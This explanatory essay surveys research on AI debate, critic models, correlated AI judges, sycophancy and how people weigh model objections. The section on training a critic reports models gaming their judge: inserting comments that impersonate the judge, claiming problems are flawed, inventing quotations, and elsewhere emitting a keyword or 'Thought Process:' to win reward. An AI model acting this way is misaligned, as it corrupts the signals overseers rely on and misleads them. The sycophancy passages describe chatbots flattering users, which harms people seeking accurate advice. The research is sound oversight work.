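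Debate helps less when the judge is better. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B reduced the gain from debate from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The two judges performed about equally well after a debate, but the larger one was much better at judging a proposer that argued alone. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt had a similar effect and reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The original prompt's warnings to distrust the proposer had apparently made the judge worse when there was no critic, which exaggerated the benefit of debate.

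### A check before deployment

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage on a small labeled sample before relying on it. The procedure below adds a test of whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

1. Collect answers from the model that needs supervision, on the kind of work it will do, and establish independently which ones are wrong. Suppose there are 200 answers and 60 are wrong.
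2. Have the judge assess each answer alone. Suppose it objects to 24 of the wrong answers and 14 of the 140 right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.0.
3. Have the critic agree or disagree with each answer. If it objects to 42 wrong answers and 7 right ones, its d′ is 2.2 and it has something to offer. If its d′ is close to the judge's, use a different critic.
4. Have the judge assess the answers again after reading one critique of each. If it now objects to 39 wrong answers and 8 right ones, it is using the critic. If its counts hardly change, better instructions or a different judge may help, but more rounds of debate probably won't.
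5. Write false but plausible objections to 20 of the right answers and give them to the judge. If it accepts most of them, it is repeating the critic's conclusions without checking them.

The fourth step can't replace the fifth, because a judge that copied every verdict from this critic would also do well on the fourth. Copying works only while the critic is trained to be right, and it fails badly if training later rewards the critic for winning.

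A sample this small can detect large differences, such as a hit rate of 40% against 70%, but not small ones. Even with nearly a thousand problems, Elasky and colleagues could rule out only gains above about 3 to 5 points for the two pairs that did not benefit. The results also go out of date. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in the automatic checking of model outputs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a verifier whose hit rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking became stronger.

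Elasky and colleagues recommend asking the critic for a claim that the judge can test, such as that a particular input breaks the program, and allowing the critic to agree. The judge should also be free to conclude that neither side has supported its case.

### Debaters with assigned sides

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds. Human judges chose between the two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

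The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single consultant produced no gain, with 51.3% of judges correct before the conversation and 48.8% after. The consultant argued for the false statement in half of the sessions, so if it were equally persuasive on both sides, it would mislead as many judges as it corrected.

The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval for their final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the gain may also have come from debates that confused people into guessing, since accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50% if everyone had guessed. A second group, whose members read the debates before discussing them, provides some evidence against this explanation.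 Its accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Judges were right more often when they were highly confident after the debate. Across both groups, 61% of all final choices were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of the choices were made with that much confidence.

The results with AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the decline narrowly missed significance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The commercial models had much less room to improve than the human judges because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 remained far more accurate than the human judges even after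 its decline, but the decline shows that debate can lead a judge to abandon a correct answer.

Carro and colleagues also told models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, to imitate the human groups. When told to hold false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8% correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to apply to ordinary use, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

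### Arguing for a position the model believes

A debater assigned a side may have to argue against what it would otherwise say. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects persuasion. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and contested opinions, repeated and rephrased the questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated these questions before a weaker AI judge.

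The models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had favored beforehand. This somewhat supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a model may favor a position because there are better arguments for it, and those arguments would help any debater, whatever it believed. None of the questions had a known answer, so the study also can't show that persuasive debaters were more often right.

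When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it tended to rate the ones against the model's own view as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge therefore shouldn't take a clear, relevant argument as a sign that the model would choose to defend that position. When the models could choose a side, they tended to defend the one that the judge seemed likely to prefer, based on a description of the judge, even when this contradicted their earlier answers. A debater's choice of side is therefore informative only if the debater has no reason to choose what the judge wants to hear.

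The judge also favored the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. A developer can avoid this by having both debaters write at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026, and then swapping the order in which the judge reads their arguments.

### What each error costs in training

If a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, a missed flaw rewards bad work and a false alarm withholds reward from good work. Suppose an answer earns 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 when the judge rejects it. Right answers then earn 1 − false alarm rate on average, and wrong answers earn 1 − hit rate. Training can push the model toward right answers only to the extent that they earn more:

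reward gap = (1 − false alarm rate) − (1 − hit rate) = hit rate − false alarm rate

Gupta and Joshi explain that when errors are random, this difference determines how fast a model learns in a common form of reinforcement learning. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing useful, and if it is negative, the model learns to prefer wrong answers.

The best critic for training is therefore not always the one with the most convincing objections. The three invented critics introduced earlier, which discriminated equally well but had different thresholds, would give these results as judges:

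| Invented critic | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio of an objection | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to object | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.50 |
| Slow to object | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.19 |

Of the three critics, the slow one's objections are the strongest evidence that an author is wrong, but it would reward 80% of wrong answers and is the least suitable for training.

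The formula gives the two errors equal weight, but missed flaws seem to do more harm in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on code with a reward gap of 0.3, where the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed flaws. With perfect rewards it scored 20.8.

Missed flaws do much more damage when the model can learn to produce them. In one experiment in the survey, random errors on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But when a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing a particular keyword, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Another model, trained with an AI judge that tended to reward the opening words of an argument, wrote little more than "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward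 by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task.

The gains in Elasky and colleagues' study were mostly of the more valuable kind. In the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced the share of all answers that the judge wrongly approved by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and false alarms changed little. For the larger Qwen pair, one critique raised the reward gap from about 0.29 for the judge alone to 0.65. But the researchers measured verdicts on a fixed set of answers and did not train a model on the results.

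### Training a critic to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train on the results. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct and stayed fixed throughout. The judge never saw an answer key. (RLAIF, in the title, is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

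Without a critic, the model learned to hack the judge. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in favor of the answer, and the critic's was the remaining share. This kept the judge's verdicts much more closely related to the truth. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, which matters if there is no answer key to show when training should stop.

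However, the critic became less useful as a source of evidence. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to important flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when told to make the strongest case against every solution.

The critic's reward explains why. If the critic agrees with a correct solution and this leads all eight votes to favor it, the critic's reward is 0. If it instead objects to an ambiguous word in the problem and one vote turns against the solution, its reward is 0.125. Objecting never earns less than agreeing, whether the solution is right or wrong, so training pushes the critic to object every time. Its stance then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as if it had been assigned a side, even though its instructions still allow it to agree.

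The critic's arguments could still help, and many pointed to steps that the solver really had skipped. Others exploited the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but this left less room to explain a subtle error. They think the critic will probably resort to hacking unless developers restrict it in some way.

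When the judge was weakened so that it could barely reason, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply then helped the judge stay accurate. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little. Rebuttals seem to be worth including mainly when the judge cannot expose a false objection without help.

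A developer could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the critic agrees or objects. Kenton and colleagues tried this with an answer key, but the critic improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge resisted changing its verdict or was inconsistent. Another option is to penalize invented flaws directly, as Shao and colleagues did for proofs with a meta-verifier. Someone using a trained critic needs to know whether it was rewarded for being right or for winning, since only the first rewards agreeing with sound work.

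The study covers only mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. A judge may find it much harder to tell a good objection from a merely persuasive one when the subject is a research plan or a moral question.

### Several judges, few independent votes

AI judges often make the same mistakes, so taking a vote among several is a weaker remedy for an unreliable judge than it appears. Nine judges who were each right 68% of the time would almost never all be wrong together if they made their mistakes independently.

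Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key came from the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

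The correlation measures how strongly two judges tend to err on the same items, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the other items, which were wrong 37% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

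Other studies give similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones when they compared pairs of answers.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt.

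But choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation (0.60) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking every judge to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Correlation also weakens a second objection. Suppose two critics each object to 60% of flawed drafts and 10% of sound ones. If their errors were independent, both would object to 36% of flawed drafts and 1% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 36. With a correlation of 0.39 within each group of drafts, the chance that both object is

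rate² + 0.39 × rate × (1 − rate)

This gives a 45.4% chance of two objections to a flawed draft and a 4.5% chance for a sound one, a ratio of about 10. The first objection multiplies the odds of a flaw by 6, and the second by only about 1.7. An author who initially put the chance of a flaw at 30% should raise it to 72% after one objection and 81% after two. If the objections were independent, two would justify 94%.

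Discussion among the judges can make them less accurate. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% when they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and those who had been right switched at least as readily as those who had been wrong. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. But in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

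Groups of human judges that voted separately after a debate, with more weight given to confident members, improved from 46% to 65%, while discussion after a debate added nothing. A developer with several judges should collect their verdicts before they see one another's, and use a labeled sample to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

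## How people respond when a model disagrees

Even a correct objection is useless to someone who doesn't notice it. A person who mentions a false belief in passing while asking for something else may miss the objection, because it may take up only two lines of a long answer.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measures how models object in this situation. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and put them into three kinds of request: a user asking directly whether the statement was true, a student asking for search terms or study resources related to it, and a professor asking for academic papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba.

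The researchers labeled individual phrases instead of whole replies, using four types:

- *Explicit refutation* states that the claim is wrong ("is false").
- *Indirect pushback* hedges or softens the objection ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification").
- *Praise* compliments the statement ("excellent and insightful").
- *Confirmation* treats it as true ("validates your finding").

Another model did the labeling, and its labels matched those of native speakers fairly well on a sample of 1,000 lines.

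The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. Typically, fewer than half of those replies contained an explicit refutation, and in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba most objected only indirectly. In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. The average reply was 47 lines long, and only two or three lines contained pushback.

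To find out which wordings correct beliefs, the researchers showed replies to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person read five replies of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. They rated the accuracy of each statement on a five-point scale before and after reading the reply. They also listed search terms they would use, which made the task look like a test of the model's suggestions.

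Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After reading one, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 46.7% of the time and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect pushback, both figures were about 29%. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. Different politeness conventions might explain the difference, but dividing 300 people among three languages and four wordings leaves only about 25 in each group, so the result needs repeating.

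If models explicitly objected to 65% of false statements, and 47% of readers then rated the statement as inaccurate, only about 31% of the errors would be both challenged and recognized (0.65 × 0.47). Some of those readers would have doubted the statement even without the objection.

The experiment used only false statements, so it can't show whether explicit wording helps people distinguish true claims from false ones. Explicit wording may also make a mistaken objection more convincing. The researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute". Models then objected more often, with less praise and hedging, but some of the additional objections were to true statements.

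### Keeping the first answer

A person who notices an objection still has to decide whether to accept it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made judgments with and without advice from an AI. Some were doctors looking for skin cancer or colon lesions. Others judged whether videos were deepfakes, headlines were true, or a defendant would be arrested again. The AI gave a verdict or a probability, without an argument.

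The AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the person's own judgment in about a third of cases, and the person was wrong in about 62% of those. Yet people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and in 20% of those where it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with a procedure that keeps the judgments independent. One person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. This procedure did better than giving advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

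The table compares how disagreements ended. The last two columns are calculated from the averages across the datasets.

| Who decided | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | d′ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who received the advice | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 52% |
| An independent second person | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | 62% |
| Someone who always followed the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 | 62% |

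The second person was hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The improvement came mostly from siding with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was usually right. On average, always following the AI would have worked equally well, although the procedure beat the AI alone in some datasets. When the second person rejected the AI's answer, that answer was right about half the time.

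Explanations from the AI did not usually close the gap. Four of the datasets included people who received explanations with the advice, in 16 variations. The independent procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 variations and less accurate in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person had little to contribute.

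The procedure also takes more work, since it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In these studies, Berger and colleagues simulated it by combining judgments that people had made alone, rather than having anyone use it. Someone who knew that a case was in dispute might judge it differently.

### How far beliefs move

People can keep their answer after an objection and still become less sure of it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the way an AI arrives at its verdicts). Each of the 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

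The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time, and their revised estimates were 66% of the time. They would have done better by adopting the AI's answer every time, but on average their estimates moved only 7 percentage points toward it.

The researchers told half the participants that the AI correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. A verdict of "over" therefore multiplies the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.8 (0.83 ÷ 0.30), and a verdict of "under" divides them by 4.1 (0.70 ÷ 0.17). The table compares participants' average revisions with what these ratios give when applied to their first estimates. The middle two rows use the midpoint of a range of estimates.

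| First estimate of "over 21" | AI's verdict | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over | About 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under | About 47% | 23% |
| 98% | Under | 78% | 91% |

By the standard of Bayes' rule, people revised their estimates too little when they were unsure and too much when they were nearly certain. The large revisions may still have been sensible. Bayes' rule takes the first estimate at face value, but someone who often feels certain and is often wrong should treat a contradiction partly as a sign of overconfidence. The averages may also combine people who ignored the AI with people who switched sides completely.

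Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their estimates. This suggests that publishing a critic's error rates may do little to improve how people use it, at least without help in applying those rates.

A person's response to one disagreement could also depend on earlier ones. If an AI contradicts something a person feels sure of and the person barely changes their answer, they probably think the AI made a mistake. Kovach and colleagues found hints that after this happened, people changed their answer less on the next photograph. But the effect was close to zero once the researchers controlled for other factors, so this is weak evidence that an apparent mistake makes people discount later advice.

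### Quiz teams that took the advice

Experienced quiz players responded to advice very differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament in which nine teams, with 23 human players in total, answered questions with the help of AI systems. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer among themselves, then saw answers from two AIs, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

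The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They adopted a correct AI answer in 94.4% of cases, compared with 34% in the ten datasets. They switched to a wrong answer on only 1.7% of the questions they had first got right, although that figure includes questions on which the AIs may have agreed with them.

Much of the contrast comes from how often people had an answer to defend. The quiz players had no answer, or were not confident in one, in 50.7% of cases, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. In the ten datasets, people had made a judgment in every disagreement, so adopting the AI's answer always meant giving up their own, which is much harder than accepting an answer when they have none.

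A quiz answer is also easier to check than an unexplained verdict. A player who can't think of a name may still recognize it and see that it fits the clues, but a viewer who is told that a video is a deepfake has nothing new to look for. Explanations that cited specific clues made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Arguments also helped people judging AI debates somewhat. But the quiz players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question, even though coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

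The teams improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed and one was right, the teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. In another part of the game, AIs could answer without permission unless their team muted them. After one answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, a player immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but teams sometimes did it much too early.

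Readily accepting an AI's answer is dangerous when the AI is wrong. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes experiments in which 1,372 participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. In the ten datasets, people who had reached the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. The comparison is loose, because some of the people who accepted faulty reasoning might have made the same mistake alone. Still, the response depends heavily on whether people have already reached an answer and whether they can check the alternative, so people don't seem to be stubborn or deferential in general.

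### Agreement as a cue

Whether the AIs agreed with each other also influenced the quiz teams. In a separate count of their decisions, teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

People can respond to agreement even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on photographs of the car and the other on its specifications. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement had a likelihood ratio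 of 1.

People followed the advice more often when shown that the assessments agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong. Showing them that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions. Agreement is usually somewhat informative in real systems, so the participants may have been applying a reasonable habit where it didn't work. But that habit can mislead someone who asks several models for a second opinion, because models often make the same mistakes.

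### People prefer a chatbot that agrees

People may also avoid objections by choosing a more agreeable model. Hall and Hart (2026, *Computers in Human Behavior*) had 438 people choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean-language article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

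People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer, more developed replies and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart did not test whether participants learned anything or made better decisions, and each participant had only one conversation. Feeling that you have learned something is weak evidence that you have. In a month-long study at the MIT Media Lab, chatbots helped 67 people spot misinformation during a conversation, but the participants did not necessarily get better at spotting it on their own, and some got worse.

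The preference for agreement also appears in larger studies. Stanford University (2026) describes one with more than 2,400 participants, in which models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did when asked for advice. Participants preferred an AI that affirmed them to one that told them they might be wrong, according to Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026). But respondents to a survey discussed in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* said they wanted more challenge and correction from chatbots. They may want this in general and still dislike it when it concerns their own relationship.

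An unwelcome objection can still change people's minds. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which talking to a disagreeable chatbot made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain. Participants saw that chatbot as highly biased but tended to see a sycophantic one as unbiased. They were right about the disagreeable chatbot, but a chatbot built to agree is just as biased.

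The sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain mainly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed them mainly for the validation. A developer might therefore be able to keep a chatbot's tone friendly while including facts that count against the user's view. The chatbot would still have to state its objection clearly, because English and German speakers in the crowdworker experiment mostly missed the point when pushback was indirect.

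### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Groups have long used devil's advocates, who resemble the challenging chatbot. A devil's advocate is a member appointed to argue against the majority, whatever that member really thinks. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published experiments comparing devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissenters led the others to produce more and better solutions to a problem than devil's advocates did, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate privately agreed with the position being argued. A devil's advocate could also lead people to think of more reasons for their original position.

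This suggests another reading of Hall and Hart's results. People who wrote longer replies to the challenging chatbot may have been reconsidering their views or building a better defense of them, and we can't tell which from word counts.

The research probably applies when a user has told a model to argue the other side. Only the model's arguments can then be evidence. Nemeth's results suggest that the user may not consider them very openly, and may become more confident simply because they have answered an opponent.

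The advantage of sincere dissent is harder to transfer to a model. A person who disagrees with a group risks embarrassment or worse, so the others can reasonably infer that the dissenter has a strong reason to speak. A model takes no such risk, and it may abandon a correct objection after one protest, while a committed dissenter keeps arguing. And Nemeth and colleagues studied how dissent affected people's thinking, not whether it changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

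A model's disagreement is closest to sincere when the model would have approved the work if it had been sound. An experiment could test how much this matters to people. All participants would see the same objections, half correct and half mistaken, but some would be told that the model objects to everything and others that it usually approves sound work. If people understood the difference, the second group would change their minds more often. If the description also helped them judge the arguments, they would change their minds mainly when the objection was correct.

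## How far to change your mind, step by step

In the experiment with photographs of faces, people changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes when they were unsure, and more than it prescribes when they were nearly certain. An important disagreement is therefore worth working through on paper. These steps suit an author deciding how seriously to take a model's objection to something they have written, such as a hardware module.

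1. Write down the chance that the work is wrong before reading the critique. An estimate made afterwards already includes some of the critique's influence, and adjusting it would count that influence twice. Past work is the best guide. If 4 of the author's last 20 modules turned out to have a bug after similar testing, the estimate for the next one is 20%.
2. Note whether you asked for criticism. If you did, only the specific points on its list can count. Willems, in *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong*, suggests asking a model to assess the evidence before telling it your conclusion.
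3. Work out whether the objection attacks the conclusion, the argument or the wording. Only an objection to the conclusion, here to how the module behaves, counts directly against the module.
4. Check the cited flaw, for example by running the input that supposedly fails. If this settles the question, go straight to the last step.
5. Ask again in a new conversation, with saved notes turned off, without saying who wrote the work. Ask neutrally whether it is correct, and use this verdict instead of the first one. Published error rates usually come from single questions like this, so they fit it better than a verdict from the middle of a long chat. If the objection returns, don't count it as a second vote, because models tend to repeat their own mistakes.
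6. Submit a repaired version, or the opposite claim, and see whether the same objection comes back.
7. Ask a model from a different developer, without showing it the first critique.
8. Compare the resulting estimate with the cost of being wrong.

### Submitting a repaired version

Suppose a critic says that a function fails on an empty list, and the author can't tell whether it does. The author adds an explicit check for empty lists, then submits the original and the revised version ten times each in separate conversations.

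If the critic raises the empty-list objection 9 times against the original and 8 times against the repaired version, the objection hardly depends on the code. Its likelihood ratio is about 9 ÷ 8, or 1.1, which raises a 20% chance of a flaw to only 22%. If the critic raises it 9 times against the original and once against the repaired version, the ratio could be as high as 9, which would raise the chance to 69%. The ratio could also be lower, because the original may already handle empty lists in a way that the critic misreads every time, while the new check in the repaired version is obvious.

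If a model also rejects the repaired version, the original may still have been flawed. GPT-4.1 rejected both versions of the module in 66 of Mahmud's hardware pairs. An author in one of these cases could fix a real bug, see the model reject the repaired module too, and wrongly conclude that there had never been a bug. The repaired-version test measures how much an objection depends on the flaw, so a repeated objection can only remove a reason to believe the model.

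If the critic objects to a different part of the code instead of repeating its first objection, the new objection is a separate claim and needs its own check.

A user can seldom compare a business plan or an opinion with a repaired version, but can often compare it with its opposite. Willems notes that a model can argue just as persuasively for a startup selling to larger customers as for it staying with smaller ones. A founder can submit each plan in a separate conversation. If the model objects about equally strongly to both, its objections do little to help the founder choose, although some of the risks it lists may be real.

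### From 20% to a new estimate

A 20% chance of a bug means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. GPT-5.4's objections had a likelihood ratio of 3.3 in the hardware tests, so after an objection the odds are 0.25 × 3.3, or about 0.83. The probability of a bug is then 0.83 ÷ 1.83, or 45%.

The table gives the same calculation for other verdicts and for an expert whose modules have a bug only 2% of the time. The ranges in brackets come from the approximate 95% intervals on the ratios.

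| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bug, starting from 20% | Chance of a bug, starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 objects | 1.7 | 30% (26–33%) | 3% (3–4%) |
| GPT-5.4 objects | 3.3 | 45% (38–53%) | 6% (5–8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 objects | 55 | 93% (78–98%) | 53% (22–82%) |
| GPT-4.1 approves | 0.043 | 1% (0.3–4%) | 0.1% (0–0.3%) |

The same objection leaves the expert much less worried, because so few of the expert's modules have bugs.

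The uncertainty about Claude Haiku 5.5's ratio also matters more to the expert. The author who started from 20% should believe there is a bug whether the ratio is at the low or high end of its range. The expert can't tell whether the module is probably right or probably wrong, so should check it before changing anything.

An objection with a low enough false alarm rate can overcome almost any starting odds against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a lottery with a million tickets. I have good reason to think your ticket lost, and when I compare its number with the winning one, they don't match. You then check it yourself and say you won. I should take this seriously despite the odds, because people with losing tickets hardly ever say they won.

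A second critic can change the estimate, but multiplying by both critics' ratios assumes that they make mistakes independently. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiplying gives a ratio of over 1,000 when both object. In Mahmud's counts, both objected to 110 buggy modules and 1 correct one, which is a ratio of 110, though it rests on that single correct module. Gemini alone objected to 3 buggy modules and 5 correct ones, so an objection from Gemini that Claude Haiku 5.5 does not share has a ratio of 0.6 and lowers a 20% estimate to 13%. The two models agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of those, so a team could accept their shared verdicts and simulate the other nine.

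### When the estimate should change what you do

A person can suspend judgment about whether a claim is true, but not about whether to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who can't decide whether a patient needs surgery. If she keeps investigating, she has in effect chosen not to operate for now. Similarly, an author who is unsure about an objection still has to release the module, hold it back or review it.

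If a review would reliably find any bug, it is worth doing when

chance of a bug > cost of the review ÷ cost of releasing a bug

Suppose a review takes 2 hours and a released bug would take 20 hours to deal with. A review is then worthwhile if the chance of a bug is above 10%, so an author who starts from 20% should review the module even without consulting a critic. An objection doesn't change that decision. GPT-4.1's objection is the weakest in the table, but its approval lowers the chance to 1%, so the author could skip the review and save two hours.

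If the review takes 8 hours, the threshold is 40%. GPT-4.1's objection no longer justifies a review, and Claude Haiku 5.5's does. GPT-5.4's objection narrowly does, but the range of 38–53% includes the threshold, so a review might not be justified.

### Finding rates that fit your own work

All these figures depend on the author's work resembling Mahmud's hardware modules, which were single modules of 6 to 134 lines, each with a specification. Most came from a public benchmark whose reference solutions may be in the models' training data, and the models did better on the benchmark modules than on newer designs.

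The difficulty of the work can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 objected to buggy and correct versions of the hardest of those modules equally often, so on similar code neither its objection nor its approval would change a 20% estimate that the code has a bug. Over the whole set of modules, its approval would lower that estimate to 1%.

How much an objection should move you also depends on the prompt. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit before giving a verdict, the ratio of its objections rose to 4.7. An objection under that prompt would raise a 20% estimate to 54%, compared with 30% under the standard prompt. Willems points out that an update can change how a model behaves while the product keeps its name, so rates measured in the spring may be wrong by the autumn.

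The model's stated confidence is no substitute for measured rates. Models that gave short answers in the hardware tests reported near-certainty but were wrong between a sixth and a third of the time. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of the 228 modules and was wrong on 48.

Authors can use their own past work to estimate how often the model objects to flawed pieces and to sound ones. The sample should include pieces that later turned out to be flawed, in their uncorrected versions, and pieces that have held up in use. Authors should choose them without considering the model's earlier feedback. They then submit each piece in a new conversation with the usual prompt and count the objections in each group.

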